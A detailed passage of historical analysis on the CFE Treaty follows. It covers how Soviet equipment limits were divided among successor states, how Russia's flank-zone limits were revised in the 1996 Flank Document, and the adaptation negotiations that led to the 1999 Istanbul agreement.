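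Russia's flank quota was small mainly because the four states with the smallest shares, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, lay entirely within the flank zone. Every tank in their national shares therefore also counted against the Soviet flank quota. Their shares totalled 870 tanks, less than 7 per cent of the Soviet total but 47 per cent of the active tanks the Soviet Union had been allowed on the flanks.

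According to Aybet, Russia later complained that these four states had taken 30 per cent of the Soviet flank entitlement. That is roughly correct for all ground equipment, including equipment in storage. For active units alone, the figure is 44 per cent.

The division restricted Russia most in armoured combat vehicles. The Soviet Union could keep 10 per cent of its active vehicles on the flanks, but Russia could keep only 5.5 per cent. Bulgaria and Romania could each keep more than three times as many there as Russia. The storage allowance did not help Russia in the south, because all its permitted flank storage was in the southern part of the Leningrad district. Meanwhile the North Caucasus, once an interior region, had become a border region next to Georgia and Azerbaijan.

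Russia also had to find room for the forces returning from abroad. Under the Tashkent Agreement it took over the rights and obligations for Soviet forces in Germany, Poland and the Baltic states until those forces withdrew. In 1990 Moscow had insisted on the right to move equipment from Central Europe into its western districts. Most of those districts now belonged to Ukraine and Belarus, and Russia's only remaining territory in the middle zone was the Kaliningrad region, between Poland and Lithuania.

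The treaty left Russia enough room outside the flank zone, where it could keep at least 4,275 active tanks in Kaliningrad and in the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts. But moving units inland meant building new barracks and depots. Zellner's *Anfang vom Ende oder neue Chance kooperativer Sicherheit* reports that in a diplomatic note of September 1993, Russia said it needed the North Caucasus district to take in units withdrawn from Central Europe.

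Ukraine had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Slocombe pointed out that Russia and Ukraine were the only parties with geographical sub-ceilings inside their own territory. Ukraine could have no more than 680 tanks in its part of the old Odessa district and 2,250 in the old Kiev district, both figures including stored tanks. To use its full share of 4,080 tanks, it had to put at least 1,150 in the old Carpathian district, in the west of the country.

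The successor states made these quotas difficult to change by copying a rule from the Budapest treaty that let a state raise its share only if all "interested" parties agreed. Neither text defines that term. Russia therefore needed its neighbours' consent to enlarge its flank quota, although Russian officers had done much of the detailed work on the division.

### From Oslo to entry into force

The Tashkent Agreement bound only the eight successors, so the other parties still had to accept them in place of the Soviet Union. All 29 states agreed to this at a conference in Oslo on 5 June 1992. The text they signed is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

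In the Oslo document, the parties declared that certain passages of the treaty "shall be understood to read" differently, and that their rights and obligations remained the same. The document did not formally amend the treaty and took effect on signature, so states that had already ratified the treaty did not have to ratify an amendment.

Most of the new wording replaced Soviet names. The Eastern group now had thirteen members, some of which had never signed the Warsaw Treaty. The list of flank territories replaced the Odessa district with Moldova and the part of the former district that lay in Ukraine. The zone boundaries still followed the Soviet map of 1990.

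The parties also required the successors together to dispose of at least the difference between the Soviet holdings at signature and the sum of their new limits, which for tanks was about 7,500. Without this minimum, each state could have counted only the weapons it admitted to having, and the rest of the Soviet stock might have fallen outside the treaty.

Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had still not ratified the treaty when European and North American leaders met in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. Hansen proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. American treaty lawyers at first rejected the idea, but he won the argument in Washington and the other parties agreed. Provisional application began on 17 July and would last for 120 days or until the last state deposited its ratification, according to a minister's statement to the British Parliament recorded in Hansard (1992).

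Belarus and Kazakhstan were the last to ratify, on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, according to Hansard (1992). The 120-day deadline was 14 November. Kazakhstan had been able to delay the treaty almost until then, although it was not allowed to keep any tanks in the treaty area.

### Gaps in the settlement

The successor states had agreed on how many weapons each could keep, but could not agree on how many each had to destroy. Lachowski gives several reasons. Much of the equipment that Russia handed over was unusable, rebel groups had taken some of it, and fighting in the Caucasus had destroyed more. Armenia and Azerbaijan did not acknowledge any duty to reduce and suggested counting their combat losses instead, which the treaty did not allow. The Oslo minimum was of limited use because it applied to the eight states jointly and did not specify which of them had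 to destroy more tanks if they fell short.

Russia and Ukraine had also not divided the Black Sea Fleet, whose coastal defence division had 175 tanks, although they had divided the permitted equipment of the Soviet coastal defence forces and naval infantry. By November 1995 Ukraine had met all its reduction quotas except for the weapons assigned to the fleet.

The treaty's limits did not cover armoured vehicles held by internal security forces, so a state could escape a low ceiling by transferring vehicles from its army to its interior ministry. At Oslo the parties made a political commitment not to increase the number of infantry fighting vehicles in such forces, except that states with few of them in 1990 could go up to 100 or to 5 per cent of their limit for armoured combat vehicles, whichever was greater. This exception was large for a country like Armenia, whose army could have only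 135 infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles combined. By 1995 Armenia said it had transferred 67 armoured combat vehicles to its internal security forces.

### Rules for a party that breaks up

A succession clause in the 1990 treaty could have settled some of these questions in advance. Moscow would hardly have signed an article about the collapse of the Soviet Union, but it might have accepted a neutral clause covering any party that divided. Such a clause would also have been useful when Czechoslovakia split in two at the end of 1992.

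A treaty clause on succession could include much of what the parties improvised. The successors inherited the old limits jointly, their shares could not add up to more than the original entitlement, and each had to ratify the treaty. Such a clause could also have required them to divide the duty to destroy weapons at the same time as the right to keep them.

Sub-ceilings are harder to divide than totals, because a total can be split in any proportion the successors accept, but a limit on a zone depends on who owns the land in it. The Tashkent negotiators wrote one rule that allowed quotas to change with events. Belarus and Ukraine received quotas of armoured personnel carriers for the Soviet strategic rocket forces on their territory, and these quotas were to pass to Russia as the forces left. The flank quotas had no comparable rule and no review date.

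Reopening the flank limits in 1992 would also have been risky. Norway and Turkey had wanted them as protection against the forces that were now returning to Russia, and the 29 states might not have agreed on new figures before ratification lost momentum. Bringing the treaty into force unchanged was probably safer, but it left Russia and Ukraine with limits designed for the Soviet Union. Both began asking for relief in autumn 1992, within months of the start of provisional application.

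## Revising the flank limits after Russia's complaint

The other parties agreed to revise the flank limits after Russia and Ukraine had been asking for relief for more than three years. By then Russia had missed the deadline for meeting the limits and had gone to war in the part of the flank zone that worried it most. The 30 parties adopted the Flank Document in Vienna on 31 May 1996. It made the zone smaller but left the numerical limits in Article V unchanged.

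### Russia's case

Russia complained above all about armoured combat vehicles. It could keep only 580 of them in active units in a flank zone more than five times the size of Germany, according to a US under secretary of state's Senate testimony, *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty Flank Document* (Davis, 1997). In June 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said the limits had to change so that the army could field another mechanised division. He wanted room for 400 more tanks, 2,420 more armoured combat vehicles and 820 more artillery pieces, according to the official US history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

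These figures, added to Russia's existing limits for active units, come to 1,100 tanks, 3,000 armoured combat vehicles and 2,100 artillery pieces. The limits for tanks and artillery would have risen by about 60 per cent, and the limit for armoured combat vehicles would have been five times as high. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, saw some merit in this complaint, because with 580 armoured combat vehicles Russia could hardly equip enough mobile units for a region with civil strife, where mobility matters most.

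In September 1993 President Yeltsin wrote to the leaders of the United States, Germany, France and Britain asking for help changing the limits. Ten days later Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Vyacheslav Kulebyakin, took the request to all the parties. He argued that international law lets a state suspend treaty obligations after a radical change of circumstances, and that the situation in the North Caucasus was such a change.

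The argument had an obvious weakness. Russia had accepted its flank quota at Tashkent in May 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the borders had changed, and while Armenia and Azerbaijan were already at war.

Russia's complaint about unequal treatment was harder to answer. From late 1993 both Russia and Ukraine protested that they alone faced regional limits inside their own territory, according to the German government's explanation in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Dokument vom 31. Mai 1996* (1996). Wallner calculated that Russia could station six times as many tanks and fifteen times as many armoured combat vehicles in the small Kaliningrad region as in its whole flank zone. The treaty was meant to thin out forces in Central Europe, yet it was much stricter about the Caucasus than about Kaliningrad, on the Baltic.

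Ukraine's case was mainly about cost, since it would have had to build barracks in the north for units leaving the flank zone. It also argued that none of its neighbours felt threatened by its forces in the zone.

### The replies

NATO governments preferred not to change the treaty while the parties were still carrying out the reductions. Officials in Vienna told The Independent in autumn 1993 that it could not be modified or rewritten. Reopening it for Russia might have encouraged Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which disliked the restrictions on stored weapons, to seek changes too. McCausland (1995) pointed out in *The CFE Treaty: A Cold War Anachronism?*, a study for the US Army War College, that most of the Russian and Ukrainian proposals might also have required a new round of ratification. NATO urged the two countries to look for solutions within the existing rules.

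Turkey and Norway, which had originally wanted the flank limits, objected most strongly. The Turkish foreign minister, Hikmet Çetin, said that changing the limits would interrupt the treaty's implementation and could start an arms race in the Caucasus. Turkey also suggested that it might withdraw from the treaty if the limits were changed as Russia wanted. France supported the two flank states in NATO's arms control task force.

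Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine feared that Russia would station the extra equipment it wanted on their territory or use part of their quotas. The Baltic states and Finland were outside the treaty and had no vote, but the United States consulted them because more Russian armour in the north would be close to their borders.

NATO eventually accepted part of the complaint. In the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote that the allies regarded the changed borders and Russia's low limit for armoured combat vehicles as legitimate questions. They did not accept all of Russia's claims about threats to its security, or the amount of equipment it said it needed.

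In February 1994, two Russian generals told the Joint Consultative Group exactly what equipment the army planned to put in the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts and how it would use it. In March, Russia asked for looser rules on stored weapons, but the group took no action. According to the German government, a settlement was close by the end of the year, but the war in Chechnya ended the talks.

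### Chechnya and the missed deadline

Russian forces attacked the separatist republic of Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, on 10 December 1994. Within a month Russia had sent more than 40,000 troops and police there, and by spring 1995 its equipment far exceeded the flank limits, according to the official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The limits did not take effect until 17 November 1995, so the excess was not yet a breach.

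The war supported Russia's argument, because 580 armoured combat vehicles were plainly too few to fight it. But it also gave Russia's neighbours reason to object, because the Russian army was using heavy weapons on a large scale close to their borders. In late May 1995 Turkey threatened to send forces to its north-eastern border if the excess equipment stayed. On 1 June the Russian high command announced that it would station a new 58th Army in the North Caucasus.

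Nobody outside Russia knew exactly how much equipment was there. Pentagon officials estimated that Russia had 3,000 tanks, 5,500 armoured combat vehicles and 3,000 artillery pieces in its flank areas, according to Lunev, in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, found it hard to understand why the Moscow press was then reporting a request for limits of only 900, 2,500 and 1,400. The holdings Russia declared for 1 January 1996 were higher than this request but well below the American estimate:

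| Russian equipment in the original flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, active and stored | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Declared for 1 January 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Excess | 597 | 3,017 | 742 |

By its own figures, Russia was about 45 per cent over the limits for tanks and artillery and had more than three times the permitted number of armoured combat vehicles.

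Russia did meet its overall limits on time, except for the equipment of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. It had destroyed or converted over 11,000 weapons, about a fifth of the total for all parties. On 17 November the 30 states issued a joint statement naming those that had not met their obligations. They also agreed in outline to settle the flank dispute by making the flank zone smaller, but left open which areas would be removed and how long Russia would have to comply. According to Wallner, the agreed term for Russia's position until the parties settled these points was "technical violation".

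### Suspend, raise, reclassify or redraw

The parties had four ways to give Russia more room.

Suspending Article V, which set the flank limits, was the most drastic option. Russia first wanted to abolish or suspend the limits, and in February 1995 it proposed a temporary "exclusion zone" in the southern part of the North Caucasus district, where the treaty's provisions would not apply. The zone would have been simple and would have recognised that a state fighting a rebellion was unlikely to keep track of its vehicles. But it would have removed the limits in the area where Russia was adding forces. According to Slocombe, Russia could then have built up enough strength there to threaten Turkey and the neighbouring former Soviet states. NATO rejected the proposal in the summer of 1995.

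Raising the numerical limits would have been more transparent, because anyone could have seen how much Russia had gained, and it would have kept a limit on the whole zone. However, Article V set the same ceiling for each bloc. If the parties had raised it by the 2,420 armoured combat vehicles Grachev wanted, NATO could have put 2,420 more in Norway, Iceland, Greece and Turkey, unless the parties gave up the principle of equality. Russia could have avoided an amendment by taking over part of a neighbour's quota, but only with that neighbour's consent.

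A third possibility was to change how Russian equipment was counted, for example by letting Russia move its stored flank equipment into active units. That would have raised its active limit for armoured combat vehicles from 580 to 1,380, still less than half of what Grachev had asked for. Russia also reclassified some equipment on its own, declaring several hundred heavy weapons, most of them in the flank zone, to be awaiting removal from the treaty area. It did not count naval infantry, a paratroop regiment with peacekeeping duties, or equipment in places that it expected to leave the zone. Wallner notes that the treaty has no category for weapons awaiting removal. If a state can reduce its declared holdings by relabelling weapons, its neighbours can learn little about its forces from the limit.

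In September 1995, NATO proposed removing some areas from the flank zone. Equipment in those areas would count under the looser limits of the neighbouring zone, giving Russia more room under the flank limits without changing the numbers. NATO also hoped to draw equipment away from the borders and towards the interior. But equipment already in the removed areas could become legal without moving.

The two sides then argued over which regions to remove from the flank zone. Russia accepted the principle but soon produced its own list, and in late October Grachev and the US defence secretary, William Perry, announced a compromise. The table shows the Russian regions that each proposal would have removed.

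| Proposal | In the north | In the south |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, September 1995 | Pskov, Novgorod, Vologda | Volgograd, Astrakhan |
| Russia, October 1995 | Pskov, St Petersburg | Volgograd, Krasnodar, Stavropol |
| Perry and Grachev, October 1995 | None reported; St Petersburg to stay in the zone | Volgograd, Krasnodar, Stavropol, Rostov |
| Flank Document, May 1996 | Pskov | Volgograd, Astrakhan, eastern Rostov, a repair depot in Krasnodar |

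Turkey opposed the Perry and Grachev map, which would have freed the Krasnodar region on the Black Sea coast from the flank limits, and the Baltic states and Finland had reservations. The United States and Turkey proposed another map in March 1996. To general surprise, Russia accepted it at the treaty's first review conference that May, although it differed little from the Western proposal Moscow had rejected the previous autumn. The deputy foreign minister, Georgi Mamedov, signalled Russia's agreement in the last hours of the conference. McCausland had thought a Russian compromise unlikely so close to the June 1996 presidential election.

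### What the Flank Document changed

The full text is in the Dutch treaty series, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1996). The document uses a legal fiction to move territory between zones. The removed Russian areas "shall be deemed to be located" in the large zone, which already included the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts. Ukraine's Odessa region joins most of the rest of the country in the middle zone. Article V keeps its wording and numbers, which now apply to less land.

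One unusual item on the list is Kushchevskaya, a repair depot in the Krasnodar region. Russia later specified that the name meant a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres around the depot, joined to the rest of the removed territory by a corridor five kilometres wide. The negotiators freed the depot from the flank limits but kept almost all of the Krasnodar coast under them.

The document gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to meet the flank limits in the smaller zone, three and a half years after the original deadline. Only Russia could use this extension, because the parties specified that no state in compliance on 1 January 1996 gained any right to exceed a limit.

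Areas removed from the flank zone would normally have been subject only to the large zone's limits, so Russia could have concentrated thousands of vehicles in Volgograd or Pskov. The parties therefore added a second set of limits for the original flank zone, which included both the new, smaller zone and the removed areas. Russia had to freeze its holdings there at the January 1996 level and then reduce them slightly.

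| Limits on Russian equipment, active and stored | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original zone, 31 May 1996 to 31 May 1999 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Original zone, from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Smaller zone, from 31 May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |

Some accounts confuse these limits. Wallner, for example, applies the original zone's limits to the smaller zone, which would have let Russia keep 3,700 armoured combat vehicles there instead of 1,380.

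The overall cuts were modest. Russia had to remove 97 tanks (5 per cent), 697 armoured combat vehicles (16 per cent) and 22 artillery pieces (1 per cent) by 1999, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996).

Moving equipment within the original zone was the more demanding requirement. If Russia wanted to keep all 3,700 armoured combat vehicles, no more than 1,380 could be in the smaller zone, so the other 2,320 had to be in the removed areas. Each of these areas, apart from the depot and its corridor, had its own limit:

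- **Pskov:** 600 armoured combat vehicles
- **Volgograd:** 552
- **Astrakhan:** 552
- **Eastern Rostov:** 310

These limits add up to 2,014, so the remaining 306 vehicles could only be at the Kushchevskaya depot or in the corridor leading to it. If Russia kept fewer than 306 vehicles there, the separate limits would keep its total below the overall limit of 3,700. The removed Russian areas had no separate limits for tanks and artillery. If the smaller zone was full, Russia could distribute the remaining 500 tanks and 720 artillery pieces among those areas as it liked.

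### How much Russia gained

The next table compares Grachev's June 1993 demand with the increase in Russia's limits for the original zone from the Tashkent figures to the 1999 figures.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra equipment Grachev wanted in 1993 | 400 | 2,420 | 820 |
| Extra equipment allowed in the original zone from 1999 | 500 | 2,320 | 720 |

In quantity alone, Russia got nearly everything it had asked for. It gained 100 more tanks than it had requested and 100 fewer of each of the other weapons.

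Russia still could not put the additional equipment where it most wanted it, because Chechnya and most of the rest of the North Caucasus stayed in the flank zone, where the limit for active units was still 580 armoured combat vehicles. That limit also covered what remained of the northern flank, from Novgorod and St Petersburg to the Norwegian border. A brigade could stay in Volgograd, but if Russia sent it to fight in Chechnya, its vehicles counted against the flank limit again. The revision therefore helped Russia base its army much more than it helped Russia fight another war in the Caucasus.

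The document listed three other ways for Russia to find room in the smaller zone, none of which guaranteed it a set number of vehicles. The parties would examine the storage rules before the 1999 deadline so that stored equipment could join active units. Russia could use temporary deployments as much as possible, and it could seek to take over parts of its neighbours' Tashkent quotas. Deployments abroad and quota transfers had to be freely negotiated, with full respect for the other states' sovereignty.

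Under a simpler settlement, Ukraine could have 400 tanks, 400 armoured combat vehicles and 350 artillery pieces in the Odessa region, effective immediately, and it kept its existing flank quota for Crimea and the three other regions that remained in the zone. It no longer had to move units out of Odessa and build new barracks for them.

### More data and more inspections

In return for the extra room, Russia agreed to report its holdings in the original flank zone every six months, instead of once a year, and those at the Kushchevskaya repair depot every three months. The depot had no vehicle limit of its own, so Russia could easily have hidden a surplus there, which may be why the parties wanted more frequent figures for it.

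Russia also had to accept up to ten additional inspections a year in the removed areas and at sites with equipment it had listed for removal. Any listed armoured combat vehicles it had not removed by 31 May 1999 would count against its limits. Ukraine agreed to one additional inspection a year in Odessa and had to notify the others when its holdings there changed by 5 per cent, instead of the usual 10.

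Two conditions reduced the value of the additional inspections. The inspecting state had to pay for them at commercial rates, whereas the host normally covered the costs after the inspectors arrived. They also could not outnumber the ordinary inspections at the same places in the same year, so states could use all ten only by also using up ten ordinary ones there. The German government expected to carry out no more than one additional inspection a year.

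### Thirty approvals

Every party had to approve the document before the new map could take effect. States differed on whether to treat it as an amendment. Germany passed a law, reasoning that the document changed a treaty its parliament had approved. The Dutch government decided that parliamentary approval was unnecessary.

From 31 May 1996 the parties provisionally applied the freeze, the Odessa limits, the flexibility provisions and the additional data and inspections, but not the new map. In the American view, Russia therefore remained in breach of the old flank limits even while it observed the freeze. Russia had a reason to complete the process, because it had to accept the new obligations at once but would get the territorial change only when all the parties had agreed.

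The parties first aimed to approve the document by 15 December 1996, but only 11 of the 30 had done so by then, according to the dates in the Dutch depositary's record, Overheid.nl's *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*. They extended provisional application to 15 May 1997. Eleven more approvals, including those of Russia and the United States, arrived in the final three days, and the document entered into force on the last day.

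American officials had urged the Senate to meet this deadline. Davis warned that if the document lapsed into review, the flank dispute would become part of the negotiations on adapting the whole treaty. The United States wanted to advance those negotiations to ease NATO's enlargement. Senators noticed the connection, and Walkling reports in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* that Joseph Biden asked the administration, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" Officials answered that without flank limits Russia would face no check at all.

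The Senate approved the document by 100 votes to none on 14 May, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67* (1997), but attached 14 conditions. Several concerned Russian troops in neighbouring countries:

- The president had to certify that NATO had affirmed that the document gave no state the right to station or temporarily deploy equipment abroad, or to take over another state's quota, without freely given consent. NATO issued a statement to this effect on 8 May.
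- The secretary of state had to seek the withdrawal of Russian forces from any party that had not agreed to their presence.
- If the United States helped in talks between Russia and its neighbours, it had to protect the neighbours' right to refuse.

The last of these conditions arose from a classified note that American negotiators had given Russia. According to the debate in the Congressional Record (1997), the United States offered in the note to "facilitate or act as an intermediary" in talks between Russia and other former Soviet states. Some Republican senators feared that Washington would press Georgia or Moldova to accept Russian forces. Davis said that the offer was meant to reassure the smaller states and applied only to voluntary agreements. According to the White House (1997), President Clinton accepted the Senate's approval but objected that at least seven of the conditions intruded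 on presidential powers.

### The neighbours' objections

Four former Soviet republics approved the document only with statements limiting what it could mean.

Ukraine objected to the way the document described the original zone. The new limits covered Russian equipment in the flank area "as understood by" the Soviet Union in 1990. That area included Crimea, where Russia still had the Black Sea Fleet's coastal defence forces, and three other Ukrainian regions. Russia might have argued that a limit of 1,800 tanks in this area allowed it to keep some of them in Ukraine. Ukraine declared that nothing in the document amounted to consent to Russian equipment on its territory, and that it could withdraw any consent it gave. It also said that the document would lapse once an adapted treaty entered into force. Russia replied only that the Ukrainian statement would not impede the document's implementation.

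Moldova said it could not accept even a temporary deployment because its constitution declares the country neutral and forbids foreign troops on its territory. Russia already had forces there without the consent the treaty required. The foreign ministry told parliament that the US Senate's conditions met its concerns, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and parliament approved the document on the last day.

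Azerbaijan obtained an exemption from Russia's options for temporary deployment and reallocation. The annex published in Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997) records the conference chairman's statement that these options would not be used in Azerbaijan's case. Azerbaijan still waited until the last day to approve, after the United States had joined it in a statement supporting this position.

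Georgia went furthest in asking for new rules. Its parliament said the flank question was not finally settled. Georgia would not discuss temporary deployments, apart from peacekeeping and exercises, until the parties had defined the purpose, frequency, duration and location of such deployments. It also would not negotiate over quotas until the parties had dealt with equipment held by separatists. It proposed that the adapted treaty set national ceilings and derive territorial ones from them, so that no state could mass large amounts of equipment in another country.

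These statements made two of Russia's options nearly useless. Russia had the right to seek temporary deployments and larger quotas, but the neighbours most likely to receive its requests had already said they would refuse or set conditions. Russia had foreseen this problem and, at the review conference, reserved the right to use other treaty flexibilities if the listed ones had not taken effect by the 1999 deadline.

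Russia attached conditions to its approval in May 1997. It wanted the adapted treaty to abolish the zones and replace them with national ceilings. It would consider continued restraint on the flank only to the extent that the other states accepted overall ceilings for alliances and limits on permanently stationing additional forces abroad. Poland, which hoped to join NATO, protested that Russia was creating an artificial link between its existing duties and a separate negotiation. Turkey had already declared that it would not negotiate anything that undermined the principle of regional limits.

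### A rewarded breach or a rescued treaty

Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott said that many senators worried about the precedent of changing a treaty to accommodate violations by a major party. The record gives them some support. Russia missed a binding deadline, suffered no penalty, received three and a half more years, and ended up with almost the same quantity of extra equipment as it had requested in 1993. It could also reasonably have concluded that threats worked better than requests. While Russia asked through the proper channels, NATO mostly told it to live with the existing rules. NATO did not produce a map until two months before the deadline, when Russia had already threatened to ignore the limits. American officials told the press that the alliance acted because it feared the treaty could collapse.

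Lunev also warned that higher limits would give Russia powerful permanent armies on both flanks, able to put pressure on the Baltic states in the north and on Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan in the south.

The administration defended the agreement by pointing to what the other parties would lose if Russia left the treaty, as Russian military representatives had at times threatened to urge. Russia's neighbours would have lost the overall limits and the inspections as well as the flank ceiling. Slocombe also argued that the agreement did not change the military balance in the north or south. That is fair if the new limits are compared with the equipment Russia already had there, which the document froze and then reduced, but they were a large change from the limits Russia had accepted at Tashkent.

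Judging by the maps, the breach did little to improve NATO's offer, although the threat of one probably led NATO to make it. The offer, made in September 1995, would have removed five Russian regions from the flank zone. The final document removed three of them, along with part of Rostov and the depot, but kept Novgorod and Vologda in the zone. By holding out past the deadline, Russia therefore got some additional land in the south removed, but a larger area in the north stayed in the zone, as did Krasnodar and Stavropol.

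On balance the revision was worthwhile. Russia's complaint about armoured combat vehicles was sound, and NATO had no good way to force Russia to comply. The smaller states also obtained terms missing from the 1990 treaty, including separate limits in the areas removed from the flank zone, more frequent data and a public statement by NATO that deployments abroad required consent. The parties would have done better to offer the same terms in 1993 or 1994, before Russia had broken any limits, when they could have presented the change as a correction of the Tashkent division.

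The settlement was weakest in the Caucasus. The parties had accommodated Russia's peacetime garrisons but kept the tight limit on active units in the area where Russia had just fought. When Russia returned to war in Chechnya in 1999, it again exceeded the limits there.

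## Replacing bloc ceilings with national and territorial ceilings

Negotiators in Vienna had already spent four months on a larger revision of the CFE Treaty when the Flank Document entered into force in May 1997. The 30 parties signed the resulting agreement in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It would have replaced the ceilings shared by each bloc's members with a national ceiling on the equipment each state owned and, for states with land in the treaty area, a territorial ceiling on the ground equipment inside their borders. The NATO countries never ratified the agreement, so the 1990 treaty stayed in force.

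### Why the blocs stopped making sense

The treaty kept the Eastern group after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still shared ceilings with Russia. This was awkward but workable until NATO decided to admit the three countries. A senior diplomat quoted in Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* said the treaty would then become "political science fiction".

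Moving the three countries to the Western group would have pushed that group's combined national limits above its ceiling of 20,000 tanks. NATO's 16 members had allotted themselves 19,142 tanks and the three newcomers could hold 3,522, for a total of 22,664. The 19 countries had only 16,540 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999). NATO could therefore have met the ceiling, but some members would have had to give up part of their national limits.

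One of the three options Zellner and Dunay describe was to keep both groups purely as accounting units. This would have required no amendment, but NATO members would have had to go on coordinating their limits with Russia.

Russia wanted to keep a group limit for NATO alone, so it proposed capping the total for any group of states with a joint military command, a description that fitted only NATO. Under this cap, enlargement could not have increased the alliance's permitted strength. Members would have had to divide the same total among more countries each time one joined, which Zellner and Dunay thought would have made a second round of enlargement unlikely.

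NATO wanted to abolish the treaty's groups of states and rely on national limits. Every state would have had the same kind of limit, independent of its neighbours' shares. The drawback for Russia was that NATO's combined allowance would grow whenever a country joined.

### Opening positions

The parties agreed on a mandate in Lisbon in December 1996 and opened talks in Vienna on 21 January 1997. They kept the five categories of equipment and the area of application, ruled out any increase in the totals, and allowed about 20 months for the negotiations.

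Besides the cap on NATO, Russia wanted to lower every state's limits to that state's actual holdings in November 1995. Depending on the category, this would have cut NATO's limits by 19 to 36 per cent and Russia's by 5 to 14 per cent. Russia also wanted to ban foreign forces from any country that had none at that date. The ban would have prevented NATO from stationing forces in Poland, Hungary or the Czech Republic, while allowing Russian forces to stay in Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine.

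On 20 February 1997, NATO proposed national and territorial ceilings, a significant cut in its members' combined limits for ground equipment, and a "stability zone" in the middle of Europe where territorial ceilings could not rise. The zone covered Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Belarus, Russia's Kaliningrad region and most of Ukraine.

The countries in that zone were unenthusiastic. Poland and its neighbours suspected that the zone would make them second-class members of the treaty, and Poland accepted it only on condition that it also included Belarus, Ukraine and Kaliningrad. Ukraine thought the zone looked like a buffer and feared that NATO and Russia would settle matters without consulting it. Ukraine was at first inclined to support a cap on alliances, because it expected Russia to respond to NATO's enlargement by forming an alliance with other former Soviet republics.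 Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine still wanted protection against Russian forces on their territory.

### From the outline to Istanbul

Both sides shifted their positions in the spring and summer of 1997. NATO pledged not to station substantial additional combat forces permanently in its new member states, which helped bring the two sides closer in the talks, according to NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016). In May Russia said it would consider territorial ceilings. In June NATO offered to cut its limits by about 10,000 items, roughly half the difference between those limits and its actual holdings.

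On 12 July US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Russian Foreign Minister Yevgeny Primakov met in St Petersburg. Russia dropped its demand for a cap on NATO and agreed that the adapted treaty could include the revised flank limits. Eleven days later all 30 parties adopted an outline, published as the Joint Consultative Group's *Chairman's Final Proposal* (1997), which replaced the bloc structure with national and territorial ceilings.

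Little happened for almost a year after that. Dunay and Zellner, in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, blame a split inside NATO. Germany wanted tight ceilings that would prevent concentrations of forces anywhere in Europe. The United States, where a growing minority in Congress doubted the treaty's value, put more weight on its freedom to send forces in a crisis. The American view largely prevailed in June 1998, when NATO proposed that states could temporarily exceed their territorial ceilings by fixed amounts.

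Russia accepted these allowances on 30 March 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia and less than three weeks after the three new members joined the alliance. In return, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia promised to lower their territorial ceilings by a total of about 1,700 items by the end of 2003. Poland agreed to its share, 763 items, only after Belarus gave up a planned 20 per cent increase and Russia said it did not want to station more forces in Kaliningrad and Pskov.

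Azerbaijan nearly stopped the process. It was the only party that refused to state its future ceilings in March, and it then blocked the appointment of the diplomat who was to coordinate the drafting. Other governments, including its ally Turkey, needed two months to persuade it to drop its objections. The Arms Control Association reported that the negotiators finished only a week before the Istanbul summit.

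### Two ceilings for each state

The signed text, OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), sets national and territorial ceilings. A national ceiling limits how much a state may own in each of the five categories, wherever in the treaty area it keeps the equipment. A territorial ceiling limits the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces on a state's territory, whoever owns them. Russia wanted territorial ceilings for aircraft and helicopters too, but NATO argued that these were too mobile for anyone to verify such a limit.

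An American tank in Germany counts towards both the United States' national ceiling of 1,812 tanks and Germany's territorial ceiling of 4,704. The United States and Canada have only national ceilings because they have no land in the treaty area.

No state's national ceiling may be higher than its territorial ceiling, so every state may keep all its own equipment at home. The room for foreign equipment is the territorial ceiling minus the equipment already in the country. The table shows how many foreign tanks each of ten states could host if it kept its full national allowance at home.

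| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
| Belgium | 300 | 544 | 244 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Spain | 750 | 891 | 141 |
| France | 1,226 | 1,306 | 80 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Czech Republic | 957 | 957 | 0 |
| Hungary | 835 | 835 | 0 |

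Germany could fill its own allowance and still host 1,260 allied tanks. Poland could host foreign tanks permanently only if it kept fewer than 1,730 of its own at home. With 1,600 Polish tanks in the country, for instance, its allies could have stationed 130 there.

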